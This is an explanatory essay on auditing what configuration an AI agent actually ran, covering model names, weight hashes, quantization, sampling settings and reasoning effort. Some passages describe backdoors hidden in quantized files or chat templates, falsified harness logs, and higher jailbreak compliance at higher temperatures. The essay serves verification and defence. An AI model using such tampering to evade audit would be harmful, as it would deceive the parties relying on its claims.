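# Defining the reference configuration of an AI agent beyond its model weights

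## What it takes to check the claim that an agent ran a given model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action, such as which message to send, which database to query, or when to stop. Companies that build or sell agents usually describe them by that model's name. Someone who rents a coding agent, or lets another firm's agent place orders, and is told "it runs X" will expect the skill and habits that go with X. This statement is hard to check because the model is only one of several things that determine what an agent does, and it is unclear how many of them the statement covers.

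The model an agent runs can affect how much its user earns or pays. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents did all the bargaining for 69 of the company's employees in a small classified market. In two of the four parallel runs, a coin toss decided whether Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, represented each person. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market with a median price of $12. Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect. The people with the weaker agent did worse and, judging by their survey answers, didn't notice. This was one pilot among colleagues, but it suggests that parties to a deal have reason to care which model an agent runs, and that they may not be able to tell from the outcome alone.

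Suppose a furniture maker uses a purchasing agent to buy steel bolts, and the agent negotiates by message with a supplier's agent. In its first message, the purchasing agent states, "I run model X." The supplier has found in past dealings that agents running X keep their agreements, so it ships before payment. The two agents agree on 40,000 bolts. Two days later, when the bolts are already on a truck, the purchasing agent cancels. The supplier argues that no agent running X would have done this and that the statement was false. The furniture maker insists it was true. The furniture maker is the provider, the party that runs the agent and makes the claim about it. The auditor is whoever checks the claim, whether the supplier, a marketplace or a regulator.

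### From weights to actions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Its weights are the numbers produced by training. Its context is the sequence of tokens it is working from at a given moment, which may include instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions. The model uses its weights and context to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

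*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-support agent with four candidate tokens. Each token's score is converted to a probability: 2.5 becomes 0.637 for looking up the order, 1.35 becomes 0.202 for escalating the case, 1.0 becomes 0.142 for asking a question, and −1.0 becomes 0.019 for denying the request. A procedure called the decoder then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case this agent denies the request about once in fifty tries. The chosen token is added to the context, and the calculation repeats for the next token.

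The random draw usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal therefore write the same step in two ways, both correct. The output is a sample from a distribution as long as nobody has fixed the generator's state, but it is an ordinary function of its inputs if that state, the weights, the context, the decoder and the numerical environment are all fixed.

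A model needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software that turns its text into actions. Anthropic describes the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this process for the company's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt, queries the model, runs any tool the model calls, adds the result to the prompt and repeats until the model gives a final response.

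In one turn of the bolt negotiation, the harness might receive the supplier's offer and place it after the furniture maker's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of tools for checking the budget, sending a message, or placing and cancelling an order. The model then generates text. The harness parses it, finds a request to check the budget, runs the check, appends the figure and queries the model again. A difference of one token can turn an acceptance into a cancellation, which changes everything that follows, including the reply from the supplier's agent.

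### Accountability by replay

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. Determining compliance requires a standard to check against. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) defined that standard unusually cleanly for ordinary software.

Their setting is a network of computers, or nodes, whose owners don't trust one another. Every node is supposed to follow a protocol. In their toy example a server has 10 units of storage to lend. If one client holds 8 of them and another asks for 5, the server must make the second client wait, and a server that grants the 5 anyway is faulty. PeerReview proves the fault like this:

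1. Each node keeps an append-only log of its inputs and outputs. Every entry carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry and from the previous hash, so a change to an old entry alters every hash after it.
2. With each message the sender hands over a signed hash of its log, and the receiver returns one of its own. Each side now holds evidence of what the other recorded. A node cannot invent a message it never received, or quietly drop one that it exchanged with an honest partner.
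3. Other nodes, acting as witnesses, fetch the log. They start a reference implementation, meaning a trusted copy of the software the node ought to be running, feed it the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the logged ones.

In the third step, Haeberlen and colleagues write, "any discrepancy indicates that i is faulty", where *i* is the node under audit. This inference holds only because they require correct nodes to be deterministic. If a correct node could answer the same input in two ways, the witness's copy might produce a different answer, and the node would be wrongly judged faulty. Real programs use clocks and random numbers, so the seed and the time of each event are recorded and reused in the replay. For a Linux file system, the team also had to write a 467-line kernel patch to remove the remaining sources of variation. Requiring determinism let them prove that no correct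 node is ever exposed as faulty.

Two features of PeerReview carry over to agents. First, a node is "faulty" only if it departs from the protocol. If a storage protocol lets users declare how much space they contribute, and zero is a valid setting, then a freeloader who declares zero is correct, even though this goes against the protocol's purpose. Likewise, if "I run model X" places no limit on the system prompt, a purchasing agent with the instruction "cancel whenever a cheaper offer turns up" complies with the claim. Second, whoever applies PeerReview must first decide which parts of a node the witnesses will replay. Anything that comes from outside those parts is recorded as input, and replay cannot show whether the input was true. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale.

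### What fails when the node is a language model

The two firms can still keep a reliable log of the messages between them, since their agents can sign messages as well as any server can. A log of what happens inside an agent is less reliable. The harness carries everything that passes between the model and its tools, and normally only the harness records it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. When they added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false records in 28 runs, the chain verified every time. In 19 of 28 runs, another harness, used exactly as released, saved records that were missing tool calls the model had made. They could detect most alterations by keeping a second log outside the harness, at the points where it calls the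 model and acts on its surroundings. On runs with a model the checks had not been used on before, comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The second log does inside the agent what countersigning does in PeerReview, which means a log fit for replay is attainable.

Random sampling can also be made repeatable by logging the seed. But *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) points out that a disclosed seed makes the node's future choices predictable, and that a node free to pick fresh seeds can keep trying until it finds one that suits it. In the paper's scheme, the parties generate the seed together by a joint coin toss. The node can then prove that it derived each past value correctly without making future values predictable.

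The same prompt can also yield different text under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to rounding. The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition, which depends on which other requests share the server's batch. A difference in the last digit can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. This problem has engineering solutions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites work by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which rewrote the relevant routines and got bit-identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, with a throughput penalty of roughly 61.5 percent.

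A party that holds the weights and controls the server can replay a run exactly. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents an audit system for groups of agents that relies on exact replay, which requires pinned weights, seeded environments, and replays run one at a time on an otherwise idle machine. On a hosted, closed model, the same check weakens to statistics over repeated replays. If the furniture maker rents its model from someone else's data center, the auditor will probably be limited to this weaker check, with no seed and no way to know what else was in the batch. Each replay is then a fresh draw and the reference is a distribution, so a discrepancy alone doesn't show that the claim is false. In the toy support case, a logged denial had probability 0.019, which is unusual but compatible with an honest run. Only an action of probability zero refutes the claim outright. Otherwise, the auditor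 needs many actions and a statistical test.

The lack of a reference implementation is a more serious problem, and none of these repairs solves it. A witness in PeerReview starts with a complete program, whereas the name "Model X" identifies, at best, a set of weights. Those weights produce probabilities only for a given context, which depends partly on the system prompt, the harness and the tool list. The decoder then reshapes the probabilities, and some services also have a router that may send the request to a different model.

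Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CertClaim*, measured what happens when auditors hold a service to a configuration that its claim never fixed. They ran an honest coding service, built on the model Qwen3.5-27B, in nine configurations drawn from the model's documentation and from common practice. Three of six published tests for model substitution rejected the service in every audit where it had switched off reasoning, the text a model writes to itself before it answers. When Lu and colleagues compared their own evidence with the default configuration alone, it led to a false accusation in 68.6 percent of honest audits, against 1.4 percent when they compared it with all nine. Collecting more data against the single default made false accusations more likely, because the tests were detecting a real difference between configurations, which a larger sample shows more clearly.

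### Reference policy, reference configuration, checkable claim

The repair is to write out what plays the part of PeerReview's reference implementation. Let a configuration be

$$c = (\theta, \lambda, s, H, T, \rho)$$

where θ stands for the weights (θ₁, θ₂ and so on if there are several models), λ for the sampling settings, *s* for the system prompt, *H* for the harness, *T* for the tools and ρ for the routing rule. Let $h_t$ be the history up to step *t*: everything the agent has received and done so far. The probability that the agent takes action *a* next is

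$$\pi_c(a \mid h_t) = \sum_j \rho(j \mid h_t) \sum_{y:\ \mathrm{parse}_H(y)=a}\ \prod_n p_{\theta_j,\lambda}(y_n \mid x_t, y_{<n}), \qquad x_t = \mathrm{build}_H(s, T, h_t)$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the harness, which builds a context $x_t$ from the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the history. Model *j* then writes a text *y* one token at a time, and the product gives the probability of that text. Many different texts parse to the same action (there are many ways to phrase a cancellation), so the inner sum adds up their probabilities. The outer sum weights each model by the probability that the router picks it, and disappears when a single model handles everything. Hydari and Iqbal's notation leaves the building of the context implicit, but a claim about an agent has to make it explicit because much of the harness's influence enters there.

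The *reference configuration* is the *c* that a claim fixes, and the *reference policy* is the $\pi_c$ that follows from it. The formula is meaningful only if everything that affects the next action is in *c* or $h_t$. For example, the harness might insert today's date into the prompt, or a note it saved during last month's order. If the configuration doesn't fix that text and the log doesn't contain it, the auditor has no reference policy for comparison.

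A claim is *checkable* if two parties with the same claim and the same log would compute the same reference distribution for every logged decision. "I run model X" is not checkable because it leaves out settings that change the distribution, such as temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. In the toy support agent, the chance of a denial is about 0.001 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.079 at 2.0. Given only the claim and a log with one denial, two auditors could assume different temperatures and compute very different probabilities for that denial without either making an error.

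"Compute" here includes approximate calculation. For a closed model, both parties may only be able to estimate the distribution by sampling from the same service, and rounding will keep their figures from matching exactly. Whether a claim can be checked depends on the claim itself, not on whether it is true.

Surely nobody who says "I run model X" means to fix six components. A provider can fix less by naming a set of permitted configurations instead of one, but it still has to say which configurations the set contains.

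### What "I run model X" could mean

Back to the bolts. The sentence came out of the purchasing agent itself, so it is one more sampled output, and a system prompt could have dictated it word for word. The furniture maker has to answer for it all the same. What it has to answer for depends on the reading:

- The agent uses some model sold under the name X. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, call this the family level, and separate it from the next two.
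- It uses a particular variant of X, such as a dated release or the version that reasons before answering.
- It uses one checkpoint, an exact set of trained weights saved at one moment, which a file hash could identify.
- It uses weights descended from X, perhaps a compressed copy, or one that the furniture maker trained further on its old orders.
- The harness sends its requests to a service labelled X, whatever the operator of that service has put behind the label. Li and colleagues treat such a service as an object of its own, with a provider, a context limit, a price, a speed and a date, and conclude that a model name is not enough to identify it.
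- X made every decision. Or only the important ones, while a smaller model summarized the supplier's long emails and a substitute stepped in when X declined a request.
- X was running when the agent wrote the sentence, with no promise about the day of the cancellation.
- X was running with the settings its developer recommends.
- X was running inside a specified harness, with specified tools and instructions. The supplier's good experience was with complete agents of this kind, never with bare weights.
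- Whatever was running, it behaves as X does.

Suppose the furniture maker paid for a service labelled X, the operator ran a 4-bit compressed copy of the weights, and the system prompt contained an instruction to cancel if the price of steel fell. The claim that the agent ran X is then true if X means the labelled service, but false if it means the released checkpoint. The instruction that caused the cancellation conflicts with the claim only if the claim also specified the agent's instructions or promised that the agent would behave like those the supplier had met before.

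## Identifying the weights: names, file hashes and number formats

Of the six components in a configuration, the weights θ should be the easiest to specify, because they are a list of numbers that stays the same until someone changes it. But "I run model X" gives only a name, and the same name can refer to different weights on different days or services.

### How much a model name covers

Li and colleagues measured hosted services for open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in the last quarter of 2025. They accept a claim about a checkpoint only with evidence about the exact released weights. A claim about a variant concerns only a named release, and they use families only to summarize statistics. A family is too broad to identify a model. For example, they put DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 in one family, although R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers and V3 was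 built to answer directly. Two purchasing agents identified only by family could therefore be recorded as running the same model, even though only one reasons through each offer before answering.

A variant name is more specific but still doesn't establish which checkpoint is running. The company serving the model may have quantized it (stored the weights at lower numerical precision), fine-tuned it or watermarked it. It may also have added safety layers, rewritten prompts, changed the default decoding settings or routed requests to a related variant. Li and colleagues list these as reasons why a visible name doesn't prove that two services run the same weights. They counted 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3/R1, each of which could have made different changes.

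They therefore write the service out as a tuple:

$$S = (v, p, \pi, W, C, L, R, t)$$

Here *v* is the variant or checkpoint label, *p* the provider, π the protocol (which request formats the service accepts and how it answers them), *W* the context policy (how much text the service accepts, not the model's weights), *C* the price, *L* the distribution of latency and throughput, *R* the reliability, and *t* the time of measurement.

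This tuple is designed for buyers comparing services, so it overlaps only partly with the configuration *c*. Price doesn't affect what an agent does next, and speed matters only if the harness reacts to it, for example by giving up on a slow request. The context policy matters because a service that cuts off the oldest messages changes the model's input. The tuple identifies the weights only by *v*, which is a label. If the furniture maker names its provider and the date, the auditor knows which service to examine but still has to find out which weights that service had loaded.

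### Names that move to new weights

Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. Google changes the model behind an alias such as `gemini-flash-latest` with every new release, and promises two weeks' notice only for breaking changes. According to OpenAI's *Chat Latest* page, `chat-latest` points to the Instant model that ChatGPT currently uses, and the company regularly updates the snapshot (the fixed version) behind the name. If an agent calls such a name, its weights can change without any change to the furniture maker's own software.

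A date in a model's name often identifies a fixed snapshot, but an undated name can be either a snapshot or an alias. For Anthropic's older models, *Model IDs and versioning* distinguishes `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, a fixed snapshot, from `claude-sonnet-4-5`, an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version. Anthropic dropped the dates from the next generation on, and `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot. Similarly, the only snapshot listed on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page is the undated `gpt-6-astra`.

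Dated names have also been redirected. In May 2025, Google announced that the name 03-25, for the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, now pointed to the May version, 05-06. A developer quoted the announcement in the forum thread *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025). According to a reply in another thread, *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, the 05-06 name was later redirected to `gemini-2.5-pro`. An auditor therefore can't tell from the form of a name whether it is pinned, and has to know the operator's rule for that name and whether the operator followed it.

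The developer in the first thread could tell that the redirection was not in force that day partly because a version field in the raw response still gave the March name. A harness can save this field with every response to record which version the operator claimed to be serving at each step, though it can't confirm the claim. Without this record, a user may have to guess whether the version changed. *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?* (2026) describes a user who had sent audio clips for scoring at temperature zero, with the same settings since April. When the scores became less consistent, the user had to ask whether Google had swapped the model. A change in the serving software could have had the same effect.

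That kind of change can still happen when the weights are pinned. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each model ID but warns that it may update the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which occasionally produces minor differences in behavior. The ID therefore fixes θ but not all of the other components. Each ID also has a retirement date. If the bolt dispute reaches an arbitrator after that date, the claim still has a definite meaning, but an outside auditor can no longer sample from the reference.

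### A distilled model under its teacher's name

When DeepSeek released R1, it also released much smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). The students were existing Qwen and Llama models, fine-tuned on text that R1 had generated.

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, lists R1 and its students under the single label `deepseek-r1`. The plain command `ollama run deepseek-r1` fetches a 5.2 GB file containing a student with 8 billion parameters, built on Qwen3. R1 itself has 671 billion parameters and takes up 404 GB, and users get it only by adding `:671b` to the label. Ollama's page makes the difference clear to anyone who reads it. But a furniture maker that used the short command and then announced "my agent runs DeepSeek-R1" would be wrong, because its agent runs the student. The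 claim would be wrong even if it referred only to the model family, because the DeepSeek-V3/R1 family, as Li and colleagues define it, has four members and none of them is a student.

The model behind the label has also changed. Willison, in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528*, noticed that `deepseek-r1:8B` had fetched a student built on Llama one week and the student built on Qwen3 the next. He recommended a longer, more explicit tag, then found that it fetched an 8-bit copy of 8.9 GB, while the short tag fetched a 4-bit copy. Someone reporting exactly what they had run would have needed to give the student's base model and number format as well as the teacher's name.

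### What hashes and signatures prove

A file hash removes this ambiguity. If the hash of the auditor's file matches the published one, the auditor has exactly the published file. The match doesn't show which file the agent's server had loaded when it canceled the bolts, since a provider can publish the hash of one model and serve another. Linking the hash to a run takes further evidence, such as attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what it ran. Customers of a closed model never receive a file to hash, but a hash published by its developer would still be of some use to them, because the developer couldn't later pass off different weights as the ones it had hashed.

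A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular key vouched for the file with that hash. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that developers sign the full-precision weights, while people who run models locally typically use a quantized copy, usually made by someone else. The maker of the copy can sign it too, but the signature would be equally valid if the copy contained a hidden backdoor. Neither signature shows that the copy came from the original. To show that, someone has to quantize the original again and compare the hashes.

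Liu and Tsai measured how often outsiders could do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files, a common format for running models locally, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no weights in that format, which left 198. Their protocol for rebuilding a file calls for four inputs:

- the full-precision source;
- the quantizing program and its version;
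- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one (calibration statistics that tell the program which weights to preserve most carefully);
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings behind the quantizing program.

None of the 198 repositories records all four. The source and any importance matrix were obtainable for 148 of them, or for 111 if the repository itself has to supply the full-precision file. Nineteen repository descriptions give the release of the quantizing program. None of the repositories records the build environment, and the GGUF format has no field for it, so it was close to inevitable that no repository would record all four. For the 44 repositories whose files are in other formats, Liu and Tsai haven't shown that the environment matters.

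In a more informative test, they tried to rebuild two files from each of four repositories that disclose an unusual amount. The published information was enough to rebuild one of the eight files. With two more facts, they could rebuild seven on an ordinary x86 processor.

One missing fact was the precision of each part of the model. A file labelled `Q4_K_M` appears to be 4-bit, but the publisher had kept some parts at higher precision. For one small model, Liu and Tsai could not rebuild any of the 23 published versions from their labels, but they rebuilt all 23 after copying the precision of each part from the files. The other missing fact was a compiler setting that decides whether a multiplication followed by an addition is rounded once or twice. In a separate test on one source file, default builds for two processor types gave different results in three of four formats. With the setting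 turned off, the results matched in all four, with no measurable loss of quality.

Liu and Tsai recomputed the importance matrix from the text that the publisher had linked, but none of the 186 entries in their version exactly matched the original. Quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights), so anyone who wants to repeat the quantization needs the original matrix.

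A copy that differs only slightly from an auditor's own rebuild may still have been tampered with. Liu and Tsai showed this by making tiny edits to the row of numbers that represents a single token in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The edits were small enough to pass all three of their statistical checks for tampering, yet the model now completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

"The 4-bit version of X" can thus describe many files, and honest people could produce several different ones from the same source. A claim meant to identify θ exactly should give the hash of the deployed file. How that file was made from X is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

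The claim should also specify which bytes the hash covers. A GGUF file contains the weights, the tokenizer and the chat template (the pattern that arranges instructions and messages into the text the model reads). Hashing the whole file is useful because attackers can put a backdoor in the template without changing the weights. But the quantizing program also writes the local path of the importance matrix into the file, so files with identical weights can have different hashes. Liu and Tsai therefore compared hashes of the weights alone. Even then, two files rebuilt on an ARM processor failed to match only because the two processor types encode blocks of zeros in different bytes, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the numbers differ.

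### Reproducing the output bit for bit

Even with the right file in hand, an auditor who reruns the model may get slightly different probabilities because of rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, set out to find which facts remove the difference. The intended use is an agreement between rival states to limit AI development, where one side must check what the other's computers did. Using unmodified versions of two common inference programs on NVIDIA chips, Cankaya got bit-identical results from repeated runs, and concludes that a prover has to record:

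1. the hardware model, such as A100 or H100 (different cards of the same model agreed);
2. the exact weights, in the number format that the server uses;
3. the way the server splits the work across several chips, recorded separately for reading the prompt and for writing the answer;
4. the software versions and any custom kernels, the low-level routines that carry out the arithmetic;
5. the batch size at each pass through the model, that is, how many requests the server processed together.

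The list covers the calculation of the probabilities, not the draw that picks each token.

The one condition is that the kernels must not use floating-point atomic additions, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. A quantized copy of Qwen3-8B gave different probabilities on repeated runs with one kernel of this kind, but identical ones with a different kernel. As an exception to the fifth item, the batch size need not be recorded if the kernels are batch-invariant, meaning that they give the same result at any batch size. DeepSeek uses batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models and, as Cankaya notes, reports minimal overhead.

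An auditor doesn't need to read other customers' messages, because in Cankaya's experiments the content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result. The auditor doesn't need the same chips either. Cankaya wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors, and for the feed-forward part of the model Qwen3-4B it matched every value captured from four types of NVIDIA chip.

### Whether hardware and kernels belong to the agent

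Since these items can affect the next action, they have to be in the configuration or the log. The log is the better place for most of them. Batch size, for example, depends on how many other people are using the same server. If it were part of the agent's identity, the purchasing agent could become a different agent several times while writing one message to the supplier. Logging it as an input takes only one integer per pass. The hardware model can go in the log too. The furniture maker could then move from A100s to H100s without making its claim false, and an auditor who wanted an exact replay would still know which chips to use or emulate.

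The answer changes when the parties, unlike a supplier of bolts, care about which hardware was used. Under a treaty on AI computing, the whole claim may be that a computation ran on particular chips at a particular batch size. Cankaya suggests requiring a party to use kernels that are sensitive to batch size, because hidden extra requests would then detectably change the rounding.

The number format of the weights belongs in the configuration in either case, because it is a stable choice by whoever deploys the model and it changes θ itself. Cankaya's rough ranking of the sources of numerical difference puts number format and precision first, ahead of the attention routine, the hardware model and the batch size.

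It is harder to decide whether the claim should mention kernels. Cankaya reports that switching between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of NVIDIA's software changed one Qwen model's internal values by 1 to 5 percent, far more than a difference in the last digit. It is unclear how often such a shift would change an agent's action. The claim can omit software versions as long as the reference gives practically the same probabilities under each. A kernel that skipped part of the context to save time would fail that test, so the claim would have to mention it.

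## Sampling, reasoning and serving settings as part of the policy

Suppose the furniture maker publishes the hash of its weights file and the supplier accepts it. The hash still doesn't determine the probability that the agent cancels, because the same weights can run at different temperatures, with more or less reasoning, and on serving software that formats their input differently. Most of these choices belong to λ in the configuration *c*. The company that hosts the model makes a few of them, and the furniture maker may not see those.

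### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Write $z_i$ for the model's score for token *i*. At temperature *T*, the softmax function becomes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature widens the gaps between the scores, which favors the top token, while a higher one makes the probabilities more even. The formula is undefined at *T* = 0, so software treats zero as a request for greedy decoding.

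Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p goes down the list from the most probable token and stops as soon as the running total reaches *p*. If *S* is the set of tokens that remain, both methods rescale the probabilities in the same way:

$$p'_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}\ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad p'_i = 0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

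Suppose the purchasing agent's next token will lead it to accept, haggle or cancel, and the model scores these three options 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At temperature 0.5, they are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the chance of a cancellation falls from about one in 11 to one in 63. Over a run of ten such choices, the lower temperature raises the chance of taking the top token every time from about 2 percent to 24 percent.

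With top-k set to 2, the agent can't pick the cancelling token, and the other two have probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269. With top-p at 0.95 and a temperature of 1, all three tokens remain, because the first two add up to only 0.910. If the temperature is 0.5 instead, whether the third token remains depends on which setting is applied first. Applying the temperature first raises the combined probability of the first two to 0.984, so top-p removes the third. Applying top-p first keeps all three, and the third ends up with a probability of 0.016. Serving programs don't all use the same order, so "temperature 0.5, top-p 0.95" can describe both an agent that sometimes cancels here and one that never does.

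The reference policy is a probability distribution. Agents with the same weights and different sampling settings therefore have different policies in the strict sense, even if nobody would notice. The settings also affect how much a single logged action can prove. In this example, one cancelling token refutes a claim of top-k 2, whereas at plain temperature 1 it is an ordinary event. (A real agent may have other ways to phrase a cancellation, and rounding can move a token across the cutoff.)

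### How much temperature changes what agents do

*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2025) tests a team of agents on 50 puzzles from security competitions, where the solver has to break a program or a cipher to find a hidden string. The experiments varied one setting at a time and counted the puzzles solved on the first attempt. With Claude Sonnet 4, the agents solved 38 puzzles at a temperature of 1.0, the highest tested, and fewer at lower temperatures. They also solved 38 with top-p at 1.0, compared with about 32 to 34 at values from 0.25 to 0.85. With GPT-4.1, temperature made almost no difference. The agents solved 20 puzzles at 1.0 and 21 at 0.6, their best result.

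The Claude result is weaker than it looks. The best scores for temperature and top-p both come from the baseline configuration, so one lucky run could account for both. A difference of four to six puzzles out of 50 is also not very large with one attempt per puzzle.

Safety tests give clearer evidence that sampling settings affect behavior. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to refuse harmful requests and measured how often each failed to refuse. Failures became more common as temperature, top-p and top-k rose. Temperature had the largest effect, and on the harder of two sets of requests, failures rose markedly above 0.8.

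*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuned versions of a Llama model complied more often on average at 0.7, but the results overlapped with the spread among versions that differed only in their random training seed. Temperature had no discernible effect on the fine-tuned versions of a Mistral model. The runs at 0.7 also used min-p sampling, which drops every token less than a tenth as probable as the top one, and so removes some of the unlikely tokens that a higher temperature would otherwise let through.

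Temperature made little difference in the agent societies simulated in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026). One agent at a time sees the opinions of all the others and picks one of two sides. For two models and three pairs of opinions, the probability of picking a side followed nearly the same curve at temperatures of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. By the softmax formula, a fivefold change in temperature should matter a good deal when a model is uncertain between two answers, so perhaps these models seldom were. De Marzo and colleagues reshuffled the list of opinions and renamed the agents for every query, so the variation in the answers may have come from the prompts, with the model nearly certain each time. They did not test temperatures above 0.5.

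Some of a model's habits persist when its sampling settings change. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. Qwen3-8B favored 5 and 7 at temperatures of both 0.2 and 2.0, and the picks failed a test for uniformity at every temperature, top-p and top-k value the researchers tried. A supplier who recognizes agents by such a habit might recognize them at any setting.

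Temperature probably matters most when the model assigns similar probabilities to several options and the run involves many such choices in sequence. This fits a negotiation over bolts better than a single vote between two opinions, so a claim about a purchasing agent should specify the temperature.

### Reasoning effort and output limits

Switching reasoning off can change behavior far more than changing the temperature does. Chen and colleagues tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with and without reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 50.0 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems with reasoning and 19.3 percent without it. It also failed to refuse 70.9 percent of the harmful requests in one test set with reasoning, but only 3.1 percent without it. The other two models changed in the same directions. The weights were the same in both conditions, so a hash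 of the weight file would not show which setting a provider had chosen.

Commercial services offer a graded version of this switch, called reasoning effort. OpenAI's levels are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, but each model supports only some of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none". Recent models also have a separate setting with a standard mode and a pro mode, which puts more model work into each answer. No effort level sets a fixed amount of text, and a model can write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens depending on the problem.

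Effort levels also differ in meaning between models. Anthropic recalibrated them between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, so "medium" allots a different number of tokens on each. The default differs too, so a request that doesn't mention reasoning runs without it on Opus 4.8 and with it on Opus 5. If the harness turns reasoning off on Opus 5, the model occasionally writes a tool call as plain text. A harness that runs only properly marked calls would skip it, and an order the model had tried to cancel, for example, would go through.

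Reasoning also adds content to the history $h_t$ that the visible messages don't contain. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive their reasoning from earlier turns, but its older models don't. Two purchasing agents with identical message logs may therefore be working from different contexts. OpenAI never returns this reasoning as readable text, though it can return it in encrypted form for use in later requests. Each response includes a field showing which rule applied to reasoning from earlier turns, and the harness should log it.

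An output limit stops the model after a set number of tokens. With both companies, reasoning counts toward the limit, so a response can end before it includes any visible text. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first. The harness determines whether a cutoff leads to a retry or leaves the supplier without an answer until the offer lapses. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, raising the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens cut the number of puzzles solved with GPT-4.1 from 20 to 10, a much larger change than temperature made for that model. They suspect longer outputs distracted it.

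### Who sets each setting

In the table below, the operator is whoever runs the model's server. This can be the furniture maker itself or a company it buys access from.

| Setting | What it changes | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-k, top-p | How the decoder picks a token | The harness, unless the operator fixes them |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model writes to itself before acting | The user or the harness; otherwise the operator's default applies |
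| Output limit | Where the model has to stop | The harness, up to the operator's maximum |
| Format constraint | Which tokens the decoder may pick | The harness asks for it; some operators add their own |
| Chat template | The exact text the model receives | The model's developer writes it; the operator's software applies it |

The person using an agent often doesn't know which settings the harness applies. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that requests to Claude Opus 4.7 were failing. Someone replied that Cursor was still sending a temperature setting, which this model no longer accepts.

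Many current models no longer let the user choose the temperature. From Claude Opus 4.7 on, Anthropic's API returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Anthropic applies the same restriction to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many companies' models, reports the restriction for temperature and top-p on Fable 5.1. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0, because lower values can cause looping or worse performance. Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, according to Vincent Schmalbach, a developer who wrote about Google's documentation. Google plans to return an error in later generations.

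Whether an OpenAI model accepts sampling settings can depend on the reasoning effort. Developers compiled a table in the forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, which shows that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when the effort is "none". If the same rule holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which has no "none" level, its users can't set a temperature.

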